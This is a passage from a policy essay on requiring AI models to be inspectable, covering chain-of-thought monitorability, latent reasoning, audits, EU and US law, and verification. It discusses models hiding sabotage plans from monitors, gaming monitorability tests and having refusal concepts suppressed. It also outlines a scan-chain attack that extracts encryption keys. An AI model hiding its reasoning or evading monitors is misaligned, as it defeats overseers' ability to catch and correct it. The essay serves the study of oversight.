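Much of this calculation is out of date because it included the cost of human labour that language models can now do. For example, a language model wrote the rules for individual weights in the sparse models. But the hundredfold figure happens to match the lower estimate of the extra computing that sparse models need. At current rates of growth, that means a delay of about 14 months. Supporters of a requirement might find this delay acceptable if it applied to every developer, but a developer that accepted it alone would probably lose most of its customers.

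### Whether the cost could shrink as chip area did

Designers accepted scan more readily once transistors became so cheap that chips had area to spare. Cheaper computing is unlikely to help in the same way, because AI developers can still use extra computing to make models more capable. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023. This lowers the cost of sparse and dense models at the same rate, so a sparse model still costs 100 times as much as a dense one.

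The share of a model taken up by parts added for inspection can fall if those parts stay the same size while the rest of the model grows. Boundary scan came to take up a smaller share of a chip in this way, and Madsen and colleagues expect the overhead of their concept module to become negligible for the same reason. They also found that all four of their measures of readability improved with more computing. But increasing model size did more to separate labelled concepts from discovered ones, while adding training data did more to make concepts match their labels. A developer that divides its computing between model size and data to get the best performance may therefore not get the most readable model.

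Better methods could also reduce the ratio. As the ParityTransformer grew from about 200 million weights to 1.3 billion, the number of tokens it needed fell from 9.4 times the baseline to 6.7 times, and the time it took per token fell from 1.47 times to 1.22 times. Multiplied together, these figures give a total overhead of about 14 times for the smaller model and about 8 times for the larger. If the overhead kept falling at that rate, it would almost disappear in a model with a trillion weights. That is a very long extrapolation from two sizes, but it makes larger experiments worth funding.

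The prospects for sparse weights are poorer. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* identifies some possible savings. For example, many neurons stop being active during training and waste computing, and software could make better use of the weights that are zero. Sparse weights might also work well in a mixture-of-experts model. But OpenAI's researchers do not expect these savings to be enough for leading models. They hope instead to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which the company released in 2020, and to look for the same mechanisms in newer models.

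### Who gains and who pays

The developer pays for the extra computing and loses any customers who prefer a faster or more capable model. But its engineers can find the cause of a fault sooner, and a hospital or bank may pay more for a model that it can explain to a regulator. IBM likewise paid for scan and saved money on repairs. A company that runs its own models and corrects their faults has some of the same incentive. A company that publishes its weights for others to run has less, because its users get much of the benefit.

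Supporters of a requirement mostly care about serious accidents, which developers have a weaker incentive to prevent. Suppose inspectability costs a developer $300 million a year and cuts the annual chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage by one percentage point. The expected benefit to society is $1 billion a year, well above the cost. But a developer worth $10 billion can lose only that much before it goes bankrupt, so its own expected benefit is $100 million a year, and it has no financial reason to pay.

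### How audits can encourage opacity

Audits and fines could give developers a stronger reason to pay, but they can also have the opposite effect. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, analyse a firm whose algorithm may cause harm without the firm's knowledge. A regulator sometimes audits the firm and fines it for any misconduct that the audit finds. The firm chooses how explainable to make its algorithm and how hard to work at preventing misconduct, and tries to minimise

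C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) × m × η(x) × F

In this formula, x is the algorithm's explainability and C(x) is the cost of moving it away from the level the firm would otherwise choose. The probability that the algorithm behaves properly is p, and Ψ(x, p) is the cost of achieving that probability. The rest of the formula is the expected fine, which depends on the chance of misconduct (1 − p), the chance of an audit (m), the chance that the audit finds the misconduct (η(x)) and the size of the fine (F).

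Lambin and Raizonville assume that explainability makes it cheaper for the firm to find and fix its own problems, but it may also make the auditor more likely to find them. Suppose there is a 20% chance of misconduct, a 50% chance of an audit and a fine of $100 million. If the audit catches 10% of misconduct, the expected fine is $1 million. If a more explainable algorithm raises that to 60%, the expected fine is $6 million. If the chances of misconduct and an audit stay the same, the firm will make the algorithm more explainable only if this saves it more than $5 million in other ways.

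When explainability helps the firm a lot and the auditor only a little, the threat of audits leads the firm to invest in explainability. When it mainly helps the auditor, the firm makes its algorithm less explainable than it would have been without audits. If an auditor can find nothing in the ordinary algorithm, the firm invests neither in explainability nor in good behaviour, and the regulator does not audit. Lambin and Raizonville suggest that a government in such a situation should consider setting a minimum standard of explainability. They also consider doing without audits where audits make things worse.

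Forcing firms to disclose how explainable their algorithms are has mixed effects too. A firm might invest more in explainability, because an explainable algorithm is a sign that the firm has nothing to hide and the regulator can audit it less. But a regulator that wants to catch offenders may audit firms with explainable algorithms more often, since those audits are more likely to succeed. Firms that expect this will invest less.

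This is an argument for premise 4, and in particular against giving examiners access without also requiring something for them to read. It is only theoretical, though. The paper's model has a single firm with no competitors, and its parameters do not come from data on real audits. Examiners can also learn a good deal about a language model by testing it from outside, so a developer would not escape detection just by making the model hard to read. Lambin and Raizonville add that firms would have a much stronger incentive to be explainable if they had to prove their innocence.

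### When a requirement makes people worse off

A rule requiring explanations can leave customers worse off even if the explanations cost nothing to produce. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) models two firms that sell an AI-based product, such as loans. The firms choose how much to explain, then the product's quality, then its price. Customers differ in how much they value quality. If firms can choose whether to offer explanations, they can appeal to different customers and avoid a price war. Requiring both firms to explain everything takes away some of that freedom, and in some cases leaves both the firms and their customers worse off.

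The title makes the result sound more hostile to regulation than it is. Mohammadi and colleagues also find that requiring explanations often benefits society, and they object mainly to requiring full ones. They published a later version in *Marketing Science* in 2025. Their model covers the reasons a firm gives its customers and leaves out accidents that harm other people. It is therefore a better guide to a law on loan decisions than to one on the architecture of advanced AI models.

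Blattner and colleagues prove that a regulator should insist on simple, fully transparent models only if the firm's interests differ greatly from the public's or if little is lost by keeping models simple. Otherwise, it should allow complex models and inspect the features most likely to reveal a conflict of interest. People who expect advanced AI to cause disasters could accept this result and still want a requirement because they think the conflict is large, while people who think developers already have good reason to avoid disasters could use it to oppose one.

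The timing of a rule also affects how much it burdens developers. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025), in *Regulating Algorithms*, consider rules that allow only self-interpretable models, and regard such limits as rigid because regulators set them before anyone has trained the model. A check between training and release can take account of the model the firm has built. It may cost the regulator more, but it avoids restricting harmless models.

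### What developers have done unprompted

Developers have already paid for much of the research on inspectability, including the work on sparse models, activation descriptions and opaque serial depth. Inspectability need not be expensive. Guide Labs' main training run for Steerling-8B used 320 Nvidia A100 chips for about 21 days, or around 161,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $320,000, which even a small company can raise.

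Research costs much less than releasing a weaker flagship model, however, and leading models still lack sparse weights and concept modules. Many businesses that use AI are also slow to address explainability. Lambin and Raizonville cite a 2019 McKinsey survey in which 39% of respondents recognised it as a risk, but only 21% said their companies were actively addressing it.

Developers did not have to sacrifice performance to get readable chains of thought, so they don't show that developers would make that sacrifice for inspectability unprompted. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) attributes readable chains of thought to "good fortune rather than inevitability". It adds two threats to those already described: rewarding a model for the wrong thing, and accidentally letting the program that grades its answers see its reasoning as well. To avoid all these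 threats, a developer would have to check its training methods carefully and sometimes reject one that improved performance.

Making models more capable does not reliably make their reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) compared capability and monitorability in small models. In one model, better performance in mathematics was associated with more monitorable reasoning, but the relationship was often negative in other subjects. In another model, the relationship was negative in mathematics and positive in coding. Training one of the models to follow instructions made its reasoning highly monitorable but substantially reduced its performance. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, but the results give little reason to expect that competition on performance will keep reasoning readable by itself.

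OpenAI took some precautions but released Astra despite its lower monitorability. The decision shows how much monitorability a developer may be willing to give up when a model performs better and seems to behave well.

### Rivals and open-weight models

Leading developers have little time to spare. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's Astra scored 166 on the group's index of AI capabilities, and its closest competitor, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, scored 164. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a 2-point gap is worth about seven weeks. An overhead of 75% would erase that lead if g is 50, and 40% would be enough if g is 10. The index is a rough measure and the gap changes with every release. Even so, OpenAI could probably accept a concept module that added 4% to its computing, but not a ParityTransformer that needed eight times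 as much.

Smaller rivals can catch up even faster than these growth rates suggest, because copying an ability is easier than being the first to achieve it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixtyfold a year. That figure depends on subjective weights, and other estimates are much lower. If the sixtyfold estimate is right, a rival could match the original model with less than 1% of the computing by the end of a 14-month delay. A developer that had spent the delay making its model readable would then be selling something many competitors could offer more cheaply.

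Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make this problem worse. A customer who dislikes the price or performance of an inspectable model can switch to one of them, and a legislature cannot recall copies already downloaded. A requirement that covered only some developers might therefore shift customers to models that are no more readable. But open weights also give researchers full access to activations, and much of the work on built-in readability has used small models with published weights. A method developed on an open model could lower the cost for everyone.

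A developer has a reason to support a rule requiring inspectability even if it would not build inspectable models alone, because if the rule delays every competitor by the same six months, none falls behind the others. This argument works better for a few large companies under one government than for a worldwide market, and a developer already behind may prefer to catch up by ignoring inspectability.

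### Exposure as a cost

Inspectability can also help people whom the developer wants to keep out. Scan chains are a good example, since they can reveal the secret keys in chips that encrypt data. Encryption hardware mixes a message with its key over many rounds, so that nobody can work back from the result to the key. An attacker with a scan chain does not have to wait for the last round:

1. The attacker gives the chip a known message and lets it run normally for a short time.
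2. The attacker switches the chip to test mode and shifts out the bits stored inside it.
3. By repeating this with slightly different messages, the attacker finds out which flip-flops hold the partly encrypted message, and uses those bits to work out the key.

Suppose the first step of encryption flips each bit of the message where the key has a 1. If the message is 1010 and the chain shows 1100 after that step, the second and third bits have flipped, so the key is 0110. Real encryption methods also scramble the bits, but one round of scrambling is much easier to undo than all the rounds.

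*ScanSAT* (2019) cites an attack of this kind from 2004 on hardware for DES, then a widely used encryption standard. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) describes attacks on hardware for its successor, AES, and for two other common methods. Some designers responded by making the chip clear its registers whenever it enters test mode, but attackers who stayed in test mode throughout still extracted the key. According to *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security* (2022), the simplest defence is to leave the scan chain unconnected when packaging the chip. The scan chain can still be used in the factory, but engineers cannot use it to diagnose a failure after the chip is sold.

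There is a legal precedent in phone networks. The US Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires phone companies to build networks that the authorities can tap with a court order. It also authorised $500 million in federal money to help companies adapt existing equipment. Security experts warned for years that intruders could misuse such access. In November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said that hackers linked to China had broken into several phone companies and copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. The hackers had also stolen customers' call records, which the companies would have kept even without the law. The breach showed that material collected for investigators was an attractive target, although the agencies' statement did not establish that the hackers had got in through the tapping systems.

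An AI developer would face a similar risk if it had to give examiners access to weights and activations, because anyone who stole that access could copy the model. A readable model might also be easier to misuse, because someone with the weights could find the concepts involved in refusing dangerous requests and suppress them. When Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed such risks in 2022, they knew of no study showing that explanations had made attacks on AI systems possible. But they were considering explanations given to customers, which reveal much less than weights do.

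Readable reasoning creates a commercial risk even if nobody steals anything. A competitor can train its own model on a stronger model's output, a method called distillation, and step-by-step reasoning is especially useful for this. Ho gives an early example in which a smaller model kept 97% of the original's ability and needed only 3% of the computing to train. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a reasoning model whose chain of thought anyone could read. The company used about 800,000 examples from that model and other sources to train smaller models, which became much better at reasoning.

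When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the full reasoning from users and showed them a summary instead. It gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. OpenAI could still read the full text, and hiding it reduced the pressure to make the reasoning look presentable. A developer can therefore protect itself from copying and keep the model's reasoning readable, provided that it shows the text to only a few examiners and they do not pass it on.

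## What a requirement could say

A legislature that accepted these costs would still have to write the requirement. Premise 5 assumes that the wording can be clear enough for developers to know what to build, and that it can still make sense after research methods change.

### Four kinds of rule

A rule could restrict a model's design, set a minimum score on a test, give auditors a right to see certain things, or make the developer publish certain facts. One-sentence drafts might read:

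- Design rule: "No developer may train a frontier model in which a layer's output returns to the same layer or an earlier one without first becoming readable text."
- Performance threshold: "No developer may release a frontier model unless a monitor reading its chain of thought scores at least 0.8 on an agreed set of tests."
- Access rule: "Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must let an approved auditor read its full chains of thought and record its activations for 20 working days."
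- Disclosure rule: "Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish its opaque serial depth and its scores on an agreed set of monitorability tests."

An advantage of the design rule is that a developer can tell whether a planned model complies before spending anything on training. The rule places no other limits on the developer. If "readable" means what it does in the definition of opaque serial depth, a model would comply even if training had turned its reasoning into gibberish.

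The wording is also crude, because it would forbid a model that runs its 60 layers twice but allow an ordinary 120-layer model with the same opaque serial depth. A legislature could limit the depth itself, perhaps to 20,000 steps, which is above the depth of any model with published weights that Sheffield and colleagues know to reason in text. But Redwood Research points out that AI agents might communicate by sharing their stored activations, which could add very little depth, so this limit would not prevent it. Design rules tend to become outdated because they describe the designs their drafters know about. A later design may avoid the wording while having the same effect, or fall under it while being harmless.

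The performance threshold sets the required result but not the method. On the scale OpenAI used for Astra, a monitor that caught 89% of real cases and cleared 90% of innocent ones would score 0.80 and just pass. Developers could reach that score with any architecture, or by improving the monitor, so the rule would still work for new kinds of model. But the tests would become less reliable as models learned to recognise them, and someone would have to keep revising both the tests and the pass mark. Developers could also game the score, and they would find out whether a model passes only after paying to train it.

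The access rule changes what an auditor can see without changing the model. How long it stays useful depends on which kinds of access it lists. If developers stopped using chains of thought, the right to read them would be worthless. Auditors would still have the right to record activations but might learn little from them. Lambin and Raizonville's analysis also suggests that some firms respond to the threat of audits by making their algorithms harder to read.

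The disclosure rule allows any design as long as the developer reports it. It needs the least revision, because an outdated figure does little harm. But it changes how developers build models only if customers, investors or legislators react to what they read.

In electronics, IEEE 1149.1 describes a particular design, while a buyer who writes a level of fault coverage into a contract sets a threshold. MIL-STD-2165 mostly required plans and reviews, a weaker duty than any of the four.

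### What Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires

Among the AI rules of the EU, California and New York, only Article 13 of the EU's AI Act directly governs how companies build systems that people can understand, and that article does not apply yet.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires companies to design and develop high-risk AI systems so that they are "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". High-risk systems include software for recruitment and credit scoring, and deployers are the organisations that use them, such as banks. The duty begins at the design stage, as supporters of inspectable models would want, but it doesn't specify a technique or a level of transparency. It serves deployers more than outside examiners, and concerns the system's output more than the computation behind it.

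A company might therefore try to comply by adding an explanation tool to an opaque network. *Regulating AI by Design*, a training module on EU law from Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection, cites research suggesting that such explanations cannot be trusted when the company's interests conflict with those of the person asking for them. For example, a hospital that feared a lawsuit over a wrong diagnosis could manipulate the explanations. The module presents inherently interpretable models as a design choice that makes it easier to comply with disclosure duties, not as a legal requirement.

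The module also describes an older design duty in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Organisations must build in protection for personal data from the time they decide how to process it, taking account of the risks and available technology, but they choose the measures themselves. European legislators have therefore already written design duties without specifying a technique. They don't have to update the law for each new method, but companies and courts must work out what the duty means in each case.

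For AI, that work is running late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Partly because companies lacked standards to supply the detail that the Act leaves out, an amending regulation moved the start dates back. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The dates are now 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*. Turning a general duty such as "sufficiently transparent" into instructions for engineers has been much harder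 than writing it into law.

### The EU's code of practice

Article 13 applies to a leading general-purpose model only when the model is part of a high-risk system. The EU deals with the models themselves through a code of practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the Act. The European Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signing the code gives a company less legal protection than following a harmonised standard would, because only a standard creates a presumption that the company has complied, as the European Parliament notes.

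According to the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the code requires companies that sign it to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, to its chains of thought, and to the version with the fewest safety restrictions. The teams that test a model before release also get access to its activations "as appropriate", along with relevant training data and enough time (the code suggests at least 20 business days). These teams must include independent outsiders unless the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

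But evaluators get chains of thought only "if available". A developer that switched to latent reasoning would have none to give them, and nothing in this part of the code would prevent the switch.

The disclosure rules are more relevant to the dispute over Astra. Before putting a model on the market, a company must give the EU's AI Office a report that describes, at a high level, the model's architecture and how it differs from the company's other models. The report must also cover changes that affect how well safety measures work. The code's examples include a chain of thought that has become less legible to people, and a new architecture that greatly improves efficiency or capability. The AI Office can ask for a detailed description of the architecture, which the company must keep for at least ten years. The public sees only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or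 reduce the risks.

The code could also affect a model's design indirectly. It lists "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" among the possible sources of systemic risk, and a company may release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin for uncertainty. A company that could not tell what its model was doing might have to conclude that the margin was too small. This could in principle rule out an architecture, but the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the outcome depends on how strict those criteria are and how strictly the company applies them.

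The code requires companies to use evaluation methods that are at least "state-of-the-art", which it defines as the forefront of research, beyond established good practice. This standard rises as methods improve, so if tools for reading activations become reliable, companies will presumably have to use them without any amendment to the code. Until then, a company and the AI Office can reasonably disagree about what "state-of-the-art" requires.

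### State laws and the White House accord

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is mainly a disclosure rule. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) reports that it took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI* adds that the transparency reports must summarise any third-party evaluations. Neither article mentions a requirement for model architecture.

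Earlier proposals in the legislature would have made third-party audits compulsory, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". Like MIL-STD-2165, the law requires a plan but lets the company decide most of what goes in it.

A company could still use the law to bind itself. According to CalMatters's summary of the bill, a large developer has to "implement" its framework as well as publish it. If a company wrote a limit on latent reasoning into its framework, it would presumably be legally required to respect that limit until it changed the framework.

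New York's law covers mostly the same subjects, according to AEI, so it does not govern how a company builds a model either. The White House accord of September 2026 came with deadlines concerning auditors. It might lead to access rules, since auditors need something to examine, but appointing an auditor does not by itself restrict a company's choice of architecture.

### Rudin's rule for high-stakes decisions

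Rudin's statement to US senators contains the clearest draft of a design rule. The rule would ban black-box models for life-changing decisions unless nobody can build an equally accurate interpretable model. Rudin would apply it to tabular data with uncertain outcomes. At a minimum, it would cover bail and parole, home loans and many medical decisions. She would allow exceptions where a model is always right or people can easily check its answers.

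Rudin's main reason is accountability. Doctors remain responsible for their patients if they can follow a model's reasoning; otherwise they have to trust the model. Rudin also argues that explanations of black boxes are often wrong about what the model did, so a rule that accepted them would achieve little.

One of her examples concerns software that New York City's medical examiner used to analyse mixtures of DNA. A federal judge ordered the office to disclose the source code, which revealed doubts about its accuracy, and the software eventually went out of use. The judge later noted estimates that the chance of a wrong conclusion exceeded 50% when a sample came from four or more people. The case supports an access rule at least as well as a design rule, because outsiders could read the code once they were allowed to see it. The same order would have revealed much less about a large neural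 network.

Because of the condition about accuracy, a company never has to make a model less accurate to make it readable. The condition also keeps the rule up to date without a change in the law. A lender could have claimed the exception at the time of the 2018 loan-default competition, but not once researchers had built the index-card models.

Much depends on who has to prove whether such a model is possible. Lenders have no reason to look for one if the regulator has to prove that it is possible. If lenders have to prove that it isn't, which is hard to do, the practical solution would probably be to require them to search seriously with current methods.

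Rudin did not propose the rule for leading language models, and it would change almost nothing for them at present. Nobody has built an equally capable model that is interpretable throughout, so every developer could claim the exception.

### Banning an architecture or testing the result

People who want rules for leading models disagree about whether to restrict the design or test the result. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argues for testing in an online post, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*. The post starts from AI companies' risk reports on their own models, which rely heavily on the argument that a model could not carry out sophisticated sabotage without auditors or monitors catching it. This argument holds largely because current models struggle to plan such sabotage without writing the details in their chain of thought. Hubinger thinks almost the only reason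 to worry about latent reasoning is that it could let models plan sabotage without writing it down.

Hubinger would therefore have companies agree to use a model internally only if it fails at sabotage under the following conditions:

1. Researchers give the model an ordinary task and a difficult act of sabotage to carry out secretly at the same time.
2. They use prompting or training to get the model to do this as well as it can.
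3. A monitor of equal ability watches, with whatever interpretability tools the company uses in practice.
4. The model passes if it cannot complete the sabotage without the monitor noticing.

The test measures whether a model could deceive its monitor, regardless of what it would choose to do on its own. A company whose model fails can return to a more readable design or improve its monitoring. Allowing either remedy answers a reasonable objection to a ban on architectures, that latent reasoning may be harmless if researchers learn to read it. The test would also stop an ordinary transformer that had learned to plan sabotage without writing the plan down, which a ban on architectures would not. One participant in the discussion welcomed this because models get better at unwritten reasoning as they grow, even when nobody puts pressure on the chain of thought.

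The hardest part is deciding how much pressure to put on the model in step 2. Researchers could train it directly against the monitor, and Hubinger thinks today's models would still get caught. In the long run, that test would probably be too severe. Hubinger suggests applying about as much pressure as the model's normal training does, which is sensible but leaves a lot to judgement.

A reply in the same discussion preferred the proposal to no commitment, but argued that companies should also make commitments about architecture. Under Hubinger's rule, a company would get the test result only after training the model, when its staff had worked on it for months and wanted to release it. They could dispute whether the test had pushed the model too hard, or claim that a better monitor had solved the problem. Retraining with a different architecture would be extremely expensive, so the company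 would probably settle for a partial fix, such as a little extra training to make the reasoning look clearer. If the architecture were banned, the company would have this argument before spending money on training.

The reply also pointed out that such tests cover only a few kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already know to look for, whereas a chain of thought can reveal something unexpected. It added that some people think latent reasoning may make a model more likely to scheme.

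Another commenter took the opposite view of timing, arguing that a company would be easier to persuade to drop an architecture from its next model once there was clear evidence of harm. The reply was that such evidence may arrive too late, because a new architecture might change how fast unwritten reasoning improves without making much difference at first. Suppose that the difficulty, in minutes, of the maths problems models can solve without writing doubles each generation with the usual design and triples with the new one. If both start at 4 minutes, the next generation reaches 8 and 12 minutes, a gap that researchers could attribute to better training data. After three generations the gap is 32 minutes to 108, but by then the company may have built too much around the new design to give it up.

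The participants also disagreed about whether anyone could write the ban. One thought terms such as "neuralese" were too vague to enforce consistently. Another said that text gradually becoming unreadable is hard to define, but that architectures with unlimited serial depth have a precise mathematical definition. The same participant thought there was perhaps a 25% chance that such architectures would become a problem, but that they could quickly become much more dangerous than unreadable text.

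Brown-Cohen and colleagues' work supports the view that a precise ban is possible. But if Pachocki's figure is right, a ban on unlimited depth would not have applied to Astra, since a model within a factor of two of GPT-4 has a definite and fairly modest depth. To cover looped models, a legislature would have to choose a maximum depth, and no experiment has yet shown at what depth monitoring starts to fail. It would make sense to combine a generous limit with a test like Hubinger's. The limit would rule out the most extreme cases in advance, and the test could catch models that learn to hide their reasoning within the limit.

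### Proposals for disclosure and access

Someone choosing a limit would need data that companies do not yet publish consistently. *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability*, from Redwood Research, is largely a plan for collecting that data. The plan would cover all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes used only for research. Redwood would include prototypes so that public knowledge keeps up with new designs, and because a company can abandon a design more cheaply before scaling it up.

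The plan includes measures other than opaque serial depth. A company could instead measure how much a new method improves a model's performance without a chain of thought, and compare this with the improvement in overall performance. If performance without a chain of thought rises much more than it has in the past for the same overall gain, the method probably encourages latent reasoning. This comparison would also catch changes in training, which don't affect depth.

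Redwood wants companies to publish evidence about monitorability, perhaps every six months, and to let outside experts see the full results and run their own experiments. The suggested experiments range from asking a model to hide a harmful task from a monitor to training it to do so. Redwood also asks companies to reveal roughly how much of their research computing and how many of their researchers they devote to architectures that could hide reasoning. Outsiders would then have warning before a company committed to a design. Companies would have to share some commercially valuable information, which Redwood thinks the public interest justifies. Reporting depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth might reduce how much they reveal.

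*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a shorter list. Developers would let third parties see chains of thought and would report four indicators: how natural the text is, how faithfully it reflects the model's reasoning, how much a monitor detects, and how much the chain of thought helps the monitor. The paper's audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them reported all four, but that each indicator had been reported by at least one leading developer. A law requiring all four would therefore cover only indicators that the industry has already reported, although companies may have measured the same indicator in different ways.

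Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, consider voluntary agreements between companies, domestic rules and international agreements. They think the choice depends on how the "monitorability tax", which is what a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning readable, compares with the benefit to society. If the tax is very small, a voluntary agreement may hold. If it is large, a developer has a strong reason to break the agreement, and a domestic law may only move the problem to another country. Since nobody knows how large the tax will be, they recommend steps that would be useful in any case: developers would publish monitorability results with each model, governments would prepare ways to verify compliance, and outside researchers would look for ways to monitor new architectures in case these replace the current ones.

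The Frontier Model Forum relies on industry norms. Its brief of January 2026 recommends developing standard monitorability tests, reporting the results, and using them in decisions. For example, a developer might reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. The brief prefers architectures that need written reasoning only "all else equal", which is seldom the case, because developers consider latent reasoning precisely when it promises better performance or lower cost. It also says that other considerations may override its recommendations, for example if training a model's reasoning directly turned out to make the model safer. The brief is useful as a statement of what leading developers think matters, but a company could adopt almost any architecture without clearly departing from it.

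An access rule could let outside researchers inspect a model without giving them its weights. Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, propose a technical standard based on a research system called the National Deep Inference Fabric. Researchers send their code to the secure system where the model runs. The code can read and change the model's calculations while it produces an answer, but the weights stay on that system, and the company can monitor what researchers do and limit how much data they take out. This would carry less risk of theft than giving auditors access to the weights.

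Bau and colleagues argue mainly from competition. They say that in early 2025, research on how reasoning models work concentrated on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI, which had better models, gave outsiders no access to their calculations. They ask the US government to fund systems that provide this access and to set up a working group on standards, but they do not propose a legal duty. McGrath, a co-author, co-founded a company that sells interpretability research and so has some commercial interest in wider access. The proposal still explains how an auditor could record activations without being able to copy the model, a practical problem that an access rule would raise.

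### The case against a mandate now

In April 2025, Amodei argued against requiring interpretability tests, "at least at this stage", because the methods were too "nascent and undeveloped". He expected such tests to become a regular part of how companies assess their most capable models. Until then, he argued, a duty to disclose safety practices would let companies learn from one another and show the public which of them behaved more responsibly. California adopted a law of this general kind five months later.

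Events since then have supported the worry about immature methods. Amodei's essay presented sparse autoencoders as the technique that restarted research after superposition had blocked it. A law written that month might well have required developers to use them. A year later, in experiments by Zhong and colleagues, sparse autoencoders gave auditors no reliable benefit, and the best tools in *AuditBench* worked from outside the model. Under such a law, developers would have spent money on a requirement that did little for safety, and researchers would have had less reason to look for better methods.

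Chip makers could have suffered in the same way. A regulator relying on Breuer and Carlan's 1982 view of scan's limits might have written a rule that steered designers of large chips away from scan, which they later came to depend on.

Supporters of a requirement can accept all of this and still want a rule on architecture now. Amodei objected to making companies run tests that did not yet work well, and a limit on opaque serial depth involves no such test. It would keep a form of oversight that leading developers already use and that interpretability tools cannot currently replace. The limit also does not favour any particular tool, so researchers' disagreement about which is best matters little here.

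Amodei's forecasts strengthen this reply. He predicted reliable tools within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035, but AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027. He called total ignorance of how such systems work "basically unacceptable". If both forecasts are right, a legislature that waits for the tools to mature will have no rule during the years when it most needs one. Amodei hoped to close the gap in other ways. Anthropic aimed for interpretability that could reliably detect most problems by 2027, and export controls on chips were supposed to give democratic countries a lead of a year or two, some of which they could use to make their models safer. Neither would stop a developer from adopting an opaque architecture in the meantime.

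A limit on depth would still risk freezing a method, because it would favour the transformer. If latent reasoning turned out to be much cheaper, and researchers learned to read it, the limit would become a burden with no benefit. A legislature could deal with this by making the limit conditional. The Frontier Model Forum recommends its preference only "until interpretability methods can provide similar levels of insight", and a law could include a similar condition: "The limit does not apply to a developer whose monitor detects as much misbehaviour without readable reasoning as the best monitors detect with it." Developers would then have a strong reason to pay for better interpretability, and also to exaggerate how good it was. The exception would therefore bring back the disputes over test results that the limit was supposed to avoid. But the developer would bear the burden of proof, and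 if it failed to meet it, it would still have to build a model with readable reasoning.

This reply answers Amodei's objection for chains of thought, but not for models with readable internal workings. A law requiring such models would have to name a technique, such as sparse weights, or set a minimum level of readability. No technique has worked in a leading model, and Gao and colleagues found no accepted measure of how readable a model is.

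## Whether compliance could be checked

Even a well-worded requirement needs examiners who can tell whether a developer has complied. They would need the code and weights to check a rule about architecture, the running model to check a rule about test scores, and the company's records to check a rule about training. Outsiders rarely have access to all of these today.

### What examiners would have to see

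The weights show how many layers a model has and how large they are. But a looped model reuses the same weights on every pass, so only the code that runs the model shows whether it loops. With the code and the weights, an examiner can work out an upper bound on opaque serial depth. Anyone can do this for a model with published weights, since its developer normally publishes the code too. For leading closed models, only the developer's staff and outsiders it gives access to can do so.

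The examiner also has to know that the inspected model is the one customers use. Cryptography can now help with this. FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, commits a company to a particular set of weights and then proves that a given reply came from those weights, without revealing them. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

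The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds, but producing proofs takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much computing as running the model normally. No company would pay for that on every reply. If examiners could pick one reply in 10,000 to be proved, after customers had received it, the proofs would add less than 1% to the computing. The method cannot show that the model the company committed to is readable, or that the company is using no other model.

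A rule about scores requires less access, but the examiner still has to run the tests, and testing monitorability means reading the model's full chain of thought. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use, based on what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service documented in May 2026. Anthropic let customers choose between the full reasoning, a summary, and a cryptographic signature without the text. OpenAI gave them only summaries. Google displayed the full reasoning in its own console but sent only a signature to customers' programs. With a signature, an examiner can confirm that nobody has altered the reasoning, but cannot read it. An examiner with ordinary customer access therefore could not run the same test on all three companies' models.

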